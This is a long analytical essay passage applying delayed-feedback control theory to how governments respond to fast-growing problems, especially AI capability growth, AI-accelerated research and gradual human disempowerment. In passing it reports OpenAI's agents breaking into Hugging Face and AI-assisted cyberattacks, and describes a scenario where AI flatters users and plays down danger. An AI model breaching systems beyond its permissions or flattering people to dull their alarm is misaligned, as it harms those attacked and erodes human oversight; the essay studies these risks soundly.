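The COVID-19 pandemic is the best-measured example of a quick loop working beside a slow one. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used mobile phone records to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses in spring 2020. Visits fell by about 60 per cent, much of it before most states and counties had told people to stay at home.

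Goolsbee and Syverson estimate that the orders explain only about 7 of the 60 percentage points by which visits fell. They compared similar businesses on either side of a legal border within the same local area. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns had an order and their neighbours in Iowa did not. Simply comparing places with and without an order would suggest that the orders halved visits. That would overstate their effect, because officials issued orders where the virus was spreading, which is also where people were most afraid. Lifting an order raised visits by a similarly small amount.

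People seem to have reacted to the danger itself. Visits fell further in counties with more deaths, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones.

The 7 points may understate the effect of government action. People in Iowa could see on the news that Illinois had closed down, and official warnings probably prompted some of the caution counted here as voluntary. The phone records also measure visits to businesses, not infections, so they cannot show how much either response slowed the epidemic.

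A voluntary response can also settle at a level that nobody would have chosen. In a model by Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, people become more cautious as daily deaths rise. Take a population of 10 million in which each patient would infect three others if nobody took care. With *d* deaths a day, caution divides that number by 1 + (*d*/50)². Infections stop growing when each patient infects only one other person, so

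1 + (*d*/50)² = 3, which gives *d* ≈ 71

Deaths therefore level off at about 71 a day and can stay there for months. If deaths fell below 71, people would relax and infections would rise again. This level is the loop's set point, and it comes from how people react to bad news, not from a decision about how many deaths are acceptable.

This quick loop has a delay of its own, because people die some time after catching the virus. When Weitz and colleagues lengthened the average hospital stay before death in their model from 7 to 28 days, deaths swung around the plateau in larger and larger waves. But the simple model did not fit their data, because in nearly all of the 17 states they examined, people began to move about more *before* deaths had peaked. The team could reproduce this only by adding fatigue, meaning that *k*₁ shrinks the longer people have to be careful.

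Waves of infection are weak evidence of a delayed loop. *A computational cognitive model of behaviors and decisions that modulate pandemic transmission* compares swings in infection rates in American states to the behaviour of a controller with lags, but cautions that the pattern is not entirely simple. Mohammed and Alsammani (2026), in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness*, get lasting waves without building in any delay, because people who withdraw from contact take time to return. In *Plateaus, rebounds and the effects of individual behaviours in epidemics*, plateaus and rebounds appear even though people merely differ in their behaviour and change it at random.

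### When several loops are worse than one

Several loops can interfere with one another. Suppose four authorities each remove a fifth of the surplus taxis a year, using a count that is two years old. Acting alone, each would have a *k*τ of 0.4 and barely overshoot. Together they have a *k*τ of 1.6, slightly above π/2, so the swings grow even though each authority could show that its own policy was cautious. Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues recognised this difficulty, and expected a polycentric arrangement to work as a system only if its centres took one another into account.

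Having many centres also makes it harder for voters to see what government is doing. Wlezien and Soroka estimated that when government spending rose by one percentage point of national output, public support for spending fell by 2.3 points in centralised countries but by only 0.2 points in highly federal ones, which is indistinguishable from no reaction. The comparison uses just 31 observations from 13 countries, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but it suggests that a country can weaken its national response by gaining quick local ones.

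Harm can also go uncorrected because each institution responds to only some kinds of it. An insurer responds only to losses it must pay for, and a court acts only when someone sues. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a white paper on AI governance, that rules often push harm from regulated areas into less visible ones, so that compliance improves while the harm continues elsewhere. The paper gives a plausible mechanism but does not measure how often this happens. Elinor Ostrom listed similar problems in her work on climate policy, including emissions that move to places with weaker rules.

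The most serious weakness is that separate loops may fail together. Suppose a society has three loops, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in 1,000. If half of each loop's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail together, all three fail at least one time in 20. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks, investors, insurers and regulators all relied on ratings from the same few agencies. When those agencies misjudged mortgage securities, several apparently separate checks failed for the same reason.

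### Anticipation, changing goals and deliberate resistance

A deeper objection is that people can understand the system they are part of and change their behaviour because they expect a correction, whereas a room cannot anticipate that the boiler will come on. Adding more loops to the equation does not resolve this objection.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists cannot predict the effects of a new policy from how people behaved under the old one, because people act on the policy they expect. In the 1960s, higher inflation tended to come with lower unemployment. When governments tried to exploit this, workers and firms came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices, and the reduction in unemployment disappeared.

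Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1977 that control theory is the wrong tool for economic planning, because correcting each problem as it arises encourages people to cause it. For example, a government may want nobody to build on a flood plain, but people build there because they know it will have to protect them once they do.

Anticipation can also shorten a delay. A driver who expects the board to withdraw licences may decide not to buy a taxi, so the surplus starts to shrink before the board acts. But the EU's AI Act gives companies a reason to release high-risk systems before its duties begin, because systems already on the market by then are largely exempt. The true delay can therefore be shorter or longer than the legal one, depending on what people gain by acting early.

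The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön raised a different objection in 1978. They distinguished correcting an error (*single-loop learning*) from questioning the goal (*double-loop learning*). A thermostat that turns on the heat below 68 degrees Fahrenheit corrects errors. Double-loop learning would include asking whether 68 is the right temperature.

From 1935 the US Forest Service aimed to control every fire by ten o'clock the next morning. It became good at this, and dead wood built up in many forests, which made later fires worse. Putting out fires faster would not have helped, because the goal was the problem. The service did not drop the rule until 1978. Revising a goal can take much longer than correcting an error, partly because, as Argyris and Schön observed, people in organisations avoid questions that might embarrass them or their superiors.

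Finally, some people resist correction on purpose, as the opponents of climate policy did. Engineers usually assume that a disturbance does not depend on what the controller does, but opponents of a law respond to what the legislature plans. A stricter proposal threatens them with larger losses, so they spend more on fighting it, and doubling the intended response may produce much less than double the correction. They can also lengthen τ through lawsuits and requests for more time. *k* and τ then depend partly on the political struggle, rather than being fixed properties of the institutions.

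### Which results carry over

There is still a latest start despite all of these objections, because it requires only that a problem grows and that the combined response has a maximum strength. If the problem outgrows everything that parliaments, courts, insurers and citizens can do together, they can no longer control it, however many of them there are and whether or not they agree. Extra centres raise the maximum, but doubling it delays the latest start by only one doubling time of the problem. Anticipation and resistance change how fast the problem grows or how strong the response is, but the same calculation applies.

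The rule that a delay is long or short only relative to the speed of the process also holds, if speed means the growth left over after the quick responses, *p* − *k*₁. The warning against responding strongly to old information holds too, but it applies to the total response rather than to each authority's share.

The exact limits of 1/*e* and π/2 for *k*τ, and of 1 for *p*τ, apply to a single loop with constant strength and delay, so nobody can use them to calculate how many years a parliament can take to respond. The rule that a swing lasts four delays is as weak a test for epidemics as it was for American policy reversals. A proof that one slow controller must fail doesn't show that a society will, because quicker loops may compensate.

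Anyone who applies the theory to a real problem should therefore estimate the problem's growth both with and without the quick responses. The two estimates could differ greatly for AI, because it may weaken several of these responses at once.

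## The speed of AI-driven change measured against political delay

Estimates of how fast AI-driven change grows depend on what is measured. The length of task that the best AI models can complete doubles about every four months, while the share of American firms that use AI takes more than two years to double. At these rates, task length would double about 15 times during a five-year political delay, and the share of firms using AI would double about twice.

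Five years is a realistic delay, roughly the time between ChatGPT's release and the start of the EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems.

### Doubling times from four months to over two years

METR, a non-profit, tests AI models on tasks that people have also done. It estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

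The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests could hardly show the limit of its abilities, and METR's range ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure any horizon above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

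Revenue has grown almost as fast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year, or doubling every four months.

Business use grows much more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) summarises a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which the share of small firms using AI rose from 23 per cent in 2023 to 66 per cent in 2026.

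The last two columns of the table convert the earlier limits into months. A correction proportional to the problem can tolerate a delay of at most 1.44 doubling times, and no fixed linear rule has a delay margin above 2.89 doubling times.

| What grows | Doubling time | Doublings in five years | 1.44 doubling times | 2.89 doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon, November 2026 reading | 3.6 months | 17 | 5 months | 10 months |
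| Task horizon, earlier 2026 readings | 4 months | 15 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Developers' revenue, 2025 | 5.4 months | 11 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Small firms using AI, 2023 to 2026 | 24 months | 2.5 | 34 months | 68 months |
| All firms using AI, Census survey | 28 months | about 2 | 40 months | 80 months |

A five-year delay is too long for proportional correction if AI-driven change is measured by business use, but not too long for the best linear rules. The delay is about five times too long even for those rules if change is measured by the task horizon. These estimates are only a rough guide for a whole society.

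A long doubling time can also mean that a technology has nearly finished spreading. Small firms' use of AI rose by only eight percentage points in the past year. At that rate it would take more than five years to double, and it never will, because too many firms cannot use AI.

### Why neither figure measures human influence

The task horizon describes what models can do in a test, not what people let them do. If it doubled 15 times from one working week, it would reach about 630 years of work. Nobody could test a horizon that long, and it would provide little evidence about whether voters could still remove a government.

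Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Doubling the length of task an AI can complete from one minute to two may change nothing in an office, while doubling it from one day to two may let an employer hand a whole job to AI.

Surveys of business use have a different weakness, in that a café owner who drafts a menu with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer whose software settles claims. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small firms, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86 per cent used AI but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their main operations. Of those using it, 84 per cent said it had not changed their staff numbers, 6 per cent had cut staff and 5 per cent had added some. All the owners had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they may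 not be typical.

Widespread use has thus not yet meant widespread replacement, at least in these firms. People could also lose influence without any rise in measured use. If the insurer's staff stop checking the software's decisions, people lose influence over claims, but the survey result stays the same because the firm already counted as an AI user.

### The case for slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI-driven change will be gradual. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it well are separate steps, and that faster invention does not make the later steps equally fast. Workers have to learn new habits, firms have to reorganise, and in fields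 such as medicine somebody has to show that the product is safe.

Electric motors did little to raise factory productivity for decades. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor, and gained much more once they redesigned the building around many small ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control and to spend more of their working time directing and checking AI. If they are right, firms will adopt AI slowly enough that even slow parliaments have time to respond.

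Some evidence supports them. A survey of more than 6,000 executives in four countries found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The executives reported that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3 per cent over three years, and they expected another 1.4 per cent over the next three (Klement 2026, *High hopes*). Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reports an earlier dip in the Census survey, to 11 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The later rise from 18 to 22 per cent suggests that the dip did not last, although the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

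### Signs that diffusion may speed up

The comparison with electricity may not hold for much longer. Factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild their factories, but a firm that already pays for an AI service can get the next model through the same subscription. An AI *agent*, which carries out a series of steps by itself, can also use the firm's existing software, so the firm may have less to reorganise. In the Goldman Sachs survey, the share of firms using AI that applied it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18 to 42 per cent in two years.

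AI developers are a useful early case because they get new models first and know best how to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

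People still provide most of the direction. OpenAI's researchers attributed the key ideas behind its latest models mainly to humans, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The company notes that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents can handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Extrapolations from METR's tests give task lengths 33 and 41 times as high, respectively.

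Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, useful work will take longer than four months to double, and there will be more time for a political response than the test results imply. A constant gap would only put real work about 20 months behind the tests, because thirty-three-fold is about five doublings.

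### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The doubling times in the table assume steady growth, but they will shorten if AI speeds up AI research. With a doubling time of two months, a five-year delay would contain 30 doublings, and the longest delay at which proportional correction can work would fall to about three months.

The strongest evidence for such a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published after 11 weeks of work inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own index of test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic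 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that its newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. For example, a researcher who writes code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

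Other figures show a smaller speed-up:

- When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, according to the blog post Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).
- OpenAI's internal version of a similar index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The research group Epoch AI measured 14 points a year for the industry since late 2024, so OpenAI's rate is about 1.2 times as high.
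- The change in METR's doubling time from four months to 3.6 amounts to a speed-up of about 1.1, well within the uncertainty of the measure.

Naam points out that part of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR itself says that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi replies that outsiders underestimate the acceleration because it becomes clear only if one counts Anthropic's unreleased models.

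The gains may also be confined to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. In METR's November update, models also had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff judged none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said in the same article that he was not surprised models fell short on open-ended tasks.

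An experiment from July had a similar result. METR let six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task volunteers had already worked on for two years. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best model achieved an improvement of about 1.5 per cent with a budget of up to $10,000. By METR's rough estimate, people spend about $2,500 on each 1 per cent of improvement, so they would have achieved about 4 per cent with the same money. Newer models may do better.

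One company's year of faster progress does not show that the speed-up will continue. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. thezvi notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear extreme risks, most expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

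Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence lengthens the recognition lag for everyone outside the company.

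The lag is considerable even for insiders. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date, which is about as long as the task horizon takes to double.

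### How fast governments reacted in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 29 September, 11 weeks later, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The breach may not have been the main reason for the accord, since Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown between the two events.

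The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded faster to an attack on his own government. On Friday 27 November, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, took some online services down after a cyberattack. Vanguard (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, sent Burnham a letter that Sunday. On Monday he told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used AI tools and that the world was at a "tipping point".

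He ordered reviews of the department and of cyber defences across government, and created a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The article describes AI's role in the attack as an assessment, not yet a forensic finding. British cyber officials said that other recent AI-assisted attacks exploited known weaknesses, but did so faster, more persistently and more cheaply.

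The table counts doublings at four months each.

| Start | Response | Time taken | Task-horizon doublings | Binding on AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the pensions department, November 2026 | Burnham's statement | 3 days | 0.02 | No |
| Breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | White House accord | 11 weeks | 0.6 | No |
| Attack on the pensions department, November 2026 | Planned agreement at the G20 summit, November 2027 | 12 months | 3 | Only if countries turn it into law |
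| Announcement of the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, July 2024 | Not yet law at the end of November 2026 | 28 months so far | 7 | No, it covers essential services and their suppliers |

The quick responses needed the agreement of few people. Burnham could speak and give orders to his own departments without a vote, and the accord needed seven signatures. The bill, which would require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours, must pass Parliament.

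Three days also understates how long the British government took to recognise the problem. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February the institute put the figure at under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Yet when Burnham took office in July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to a Financial Times passage quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). Nearly a year passed between the institute's report and his statement.

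The institute's letter says that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but calls this highly uncertain. It adds that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" under which developers disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. He admitted that the world could not wait until the summit to act. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that the United States belongs to the G20 and that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

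G20 declarations are not legally binding, so members would then have to pass national laws. If every member moved as quickly as Illinois, which took five months to adopt its law and allowed 18 more before the main duties apply, those duties would start in October 2029. That is almost three years after the attack, enough time for about nine doublings of the task horizon.

### Whether AI can make governments faster

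AI could shorten some of these lags. In 2025 British officials tested an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. It sorted the responses into themes much as officials did, and the government estimated that using it widely could save 75,000 working days a year. This would help officials learn sooner what people are complaining about.

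Recognising dangers in AI itself is harder to automate. METR's staff found no use for the tests models designed, so a regulator still needs people who can design useful ones. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of only about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's.

Drafting laws is easy to speed up. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write and revise laws, and forecast that this would make lawmaking 70 per cent faster. However, its rulers don't need a majority in an elected parliament to pass laws.

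In most democracies, drafting is a small part of the delay. If writing and analysis take up a fifth of a five-year process and AI reduces that time to zero, the process still takes four years, during which the task horizon doubles 12 times. The remaining time is spent negotiating, voting, giving companies notice and hiring inspectors, and legislators may not want a machine to negotiate for them.

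Enforcement offers larger gains where the authorities have good records. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. But automated enforcement can multiply a mistake. From 2016 an Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which used a simple calculation rather than AI, compared welfare payments with averaged income figures and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme issued these demands automatically, but the government did not agree to refunds until 2020.

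Companies and lobbyists can use the same tools to slow a government down. When American regulators asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, they received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted over 7 million of them with ordinary software. Language models can now word each fake comment differently, which makes the fakes harder to filter out.

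## The argument that correction will come too late to restore human influence

A government that falls behind a problem can usually catch up later, as long as voters can still make it act. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters will always be able to. In their account, economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, bargaining and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

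A government that relies on human soldiers and police cannot be sure they will obey. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces let them pass. A government with automated police would not face this uncertainty.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce this dependence in three areas at once. Employers who can replace workers have less reason to bargain with them, and people without wages have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to please its citizens. If AI also produces most news, entertainment and companionship, it shapes what people want and believe. Each loss makes the others harder to resist. For example, people might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing them can spend some of that profit on lobbying. In *Position*, a shorter version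 for a machine-learning conference, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add that where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.

Their main historical comparison is with *rentier states*, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their people's work. Michael Ross and other political scientists have found that oil wealth helps autocrats stay in power, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), using data going back to the nineteenth century, found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one.

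In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi quotes a more basic objection from the economist Tyler Cowen: "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" The blogger replies that nobody steered society as a whole, but every powerful group needed many people to cooperate, so a system that treated those people badly enough broke down.

### Five premises

Kulveit and colleagues expect protective feedback to fail and AI to speed up economic and cultural change. But they do not compare the speed of the loss with the length of political delays, or work out when a response would have to start. Combining their account with the theory of delayed correction gives a stricter argument, with five premises:

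1. Loss of influence reinforces itself.
2. The loss is fast compared with political delay.
3. People's power to correct the loss shrinks as they lose influence.
4. The warning signal is weak, because prosperity and convenience can rise in the meantime.
5. No faster response, and no rule adopted in advance, makes up for the delay.

If all five are true, people will no longer be able to restore their influence by the time they try.

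### Does the loss feed on itself?

The argument that correction will come too late rests on the links between the economy, the state and culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, questions the economic link, arguing that people would lose their jobs but keep their economic power. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

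Most people own too little for this to protect them. The poorer half of American households holds about 2.5 per cent of household wealth, so they would depend on the tax. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, by one of the paper's co-authors, calls this kind of answer a shell game because it shifts the burden to another institution. Critics who accept that people may lose economic power say the state will step in, but AI may also weaken the state.

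thezvi doubts that even owners would stay in charge, because those who stop to check their AI's decisions would lose money to those who let it run. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* answers that an owner can leave every decision to an AI and still keep the profits. Its main conclusion is that power would probably become concentrated in a few people's hands. It guesses that everyone losing power, despite well-behaved AI, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's.

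The premise is therefore plausible for people who live on wages, and much weaker for large owners and heads of government.

### Is it faster than politics?

Changes in human influence should follow firms' use of AI more closely than they follow AI test scores. Firms' use takes more than two years to double, so a five-year political delay is long but does not make correction hopeless.

Forecasts of the loss of human influence are only guesses. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd thinks the process could take five to ten years, so a single law could take up half of that time or all of it. thezvi also quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who thought in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. If he is right about the order, the last chance to start a correction in time could pass years before the worst harm.

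*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead that most of the work can wait because the process is slow. People will understand the problem much better once it begins, the paper claims, and will have powerful AI to help them solve it. This is a good argument when a problem stays reversible while people learn. thezvi replies that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and that some early steps, such as releasing very capable models to everyone, may be impossible to undo.

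### Do people lose the power to correct it?

The dredger on the lake rusted at a steady rate, whatever the weed did. People's power to resist might instead shrink because of the loss itself. Suppose *x* is the share of influence they have already lost, and it grows at rate *p*. They push back with strength *k*, multiplied by the share of influence they still have:

*x*′(*t*) = *p*·*x*(*t*) − *k*·(1 − *x*(*t*))·*x*(*t*)

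The loss shrinks only while *k*·(1 − *x*) is greater than *p*, which means while

*x* < 1 − *p*/*k*

The factor 1 − *x* creates a deadline. Without it, a response with *k* above *p* would work no matter when it began. The table assumes that people have lost 2 per cent of their influence at the start and do nothing until they respond.

| Full-strength response compared with growth | Reversible until people have lost | Latest start if the loss doubles every year | Latest start if it doubles every 28 months |
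|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as strong | 20% | 3.3 years | 7.8 years |
| 2 times as strong | 50% | 4.6 years | 10.8 years |
| 4 times as strong | 75% | 5.2 years | 12.2 years |

There is no deadline if AI's advance slows in the same proportion as people's power to resist, perhaps because the remaining jobs are the hardest to automate. Growth is then *p*·(1 − *x*), the two (1 − *x*) factors cancel, and any response with *k* above *p* works at any stage. So the argument holds only if people's power falls faster than AI's advance slows, and nobody has measured either.

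There is some evidence that skills fade when AI takes over a task. At four Polish clinics, doctors used AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced AI, but in only 22 per cent when they worked without it afterwards (Budzyń et al., 2025). The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, and losing skill at colonoscopy is very different from losing political influence. But a ministry that wants to take a decision back from AI will need staff who can still make it.

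Critics point out that people keep their votes and property when they lose their jobs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. thezvi, who otherwise agrees with Kulveit and colleagues, also doubts that taxes matter so much, and recalls the American politician Mitt Romney's complaint about the "47 per cent" who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. These examples show that individuals can keep their influence without working, but they are weaker evidence about a society that needs hardly anyone's work, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves.

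The Industrial Revolution supports both sides. The historian Robert Allen estimates that output per British worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Correction did come, though it took more than half a century: wages began to catch up, Parliament limited working hours, and most men eventually got the vote. During that time, however, factories needed more and more workers, so a strike could stop production. If AI could do the strikers' work, a strike would do the employer much less harm.

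### Would people notice in time?

Some dangers are noticed quickly. The British prime minister spoke about the cyberattack on his government's pensions department within three days. Attackers can hide, but usually not for years. According to the security firm Mandiant, victims in 2024 took a median of 11 days to discover an intrusion.

People may lose influence even as their incomes rise. If wages rise by 2 per cent a year while the economy grows by 10 per cent, then after ten years workers are 22 per cent better off, but wages' share of the economy has fallen by more than half. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this *relative* loss from an *absolute* one, in which people can no longer obtain what they need. People might object only to the absolute loss, which comes later.

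Statisticians could still see the share fall. Suppose it varies randomly by about one percentage point from year to year, and economists accept a trend once it is twice its standard error. With *n* yearly readings, the standard error is √[12/(*n*³ − *n*)] percentage points a year.

| Yearly fall in labour's share | Readings needed to detect it | Total fall by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 3 points |
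| 0.3 points | 9 | 2.4 points |
| 0.1 points | 17 | 1.6 points |

A slow, steady fall takes longer to detect, but less has been lost by the time economists detect it, which weakens the premise. A fall that accelerates is more dangerous. If economists notice a loss of two points and the response takes five years, the loss grows to about nine points if it doubles every 28 months. If it doubles every year, it reaches 64 points, more than American workers' entire share.

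Economists would also have to agree on what caused any fall in workers' share of income. In American business, that share fell from about 63 per cent in 2000 to about 57 per cent in the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT. Economists still dispute how much of that fall was caused by imports, automation, powerful companies or changes in accounting. In 2025 the share was about 54 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Economists cannot tell from that figure alone whether AI has begun to contribute.

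Voters' leverage is even harder to measure. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that average citizens had almost no influence of their own once the analysis accounted for what wealthy people and interest groups wanted. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the same data and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. When they disagreed, the rich won 53 per cent of the time and middle-income Americans won 47 per cent. If researchers cannot agree on how much influence voters have now, they would struggle to detect a modest fall in it.

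Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, along with its role in company decisions, culture and government. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests recording how often people challenge an AI's recommendations.

| Indicator | Possible sign of lost influence | Data today |
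|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | It falls while output grows | Regular official statistics |
| How far policy follows public opinion | Opinion changes and policy does not | Occasional academic studies |
| Large company decisions that no person approves | Their number rises | No regular statistics |
| How often officials overrule AI advice | They almost never do | No regular statistics |
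| AI's share of what people read and watch | It rises | Rough estimates |

None of these is proof on its own. Officials might stop overruling an AI because they have given up checking it, or because its advice has improved.

People may become alarmed without waiting for any of these numbers. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Such concern could act as feedforward, bringing restrictions before the worst harm occurs.

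People can distrust a technology and still use it every day. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a hypothetical scenario in which the alarm fades, although its own view is more optimistic. In the scenario, many people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, companies supply it, and users dismiss warnings from anyone else as attacks. For now, the public seems more worried than the premise suggests, although they may not be worried about losing influence.

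### Could anything faster make up for the delay?

Strikes, boycotts, lawsuits and quick reactions by insurers can all hold back a problem while a parliament deliberates. Replacing people with AI could weaken several of these seemingly independent responses at once, because a strike needs an employer who will miss the work, a boycott needs customers whose money matters, and a lawsuit needs someone who can afford a lawyer.

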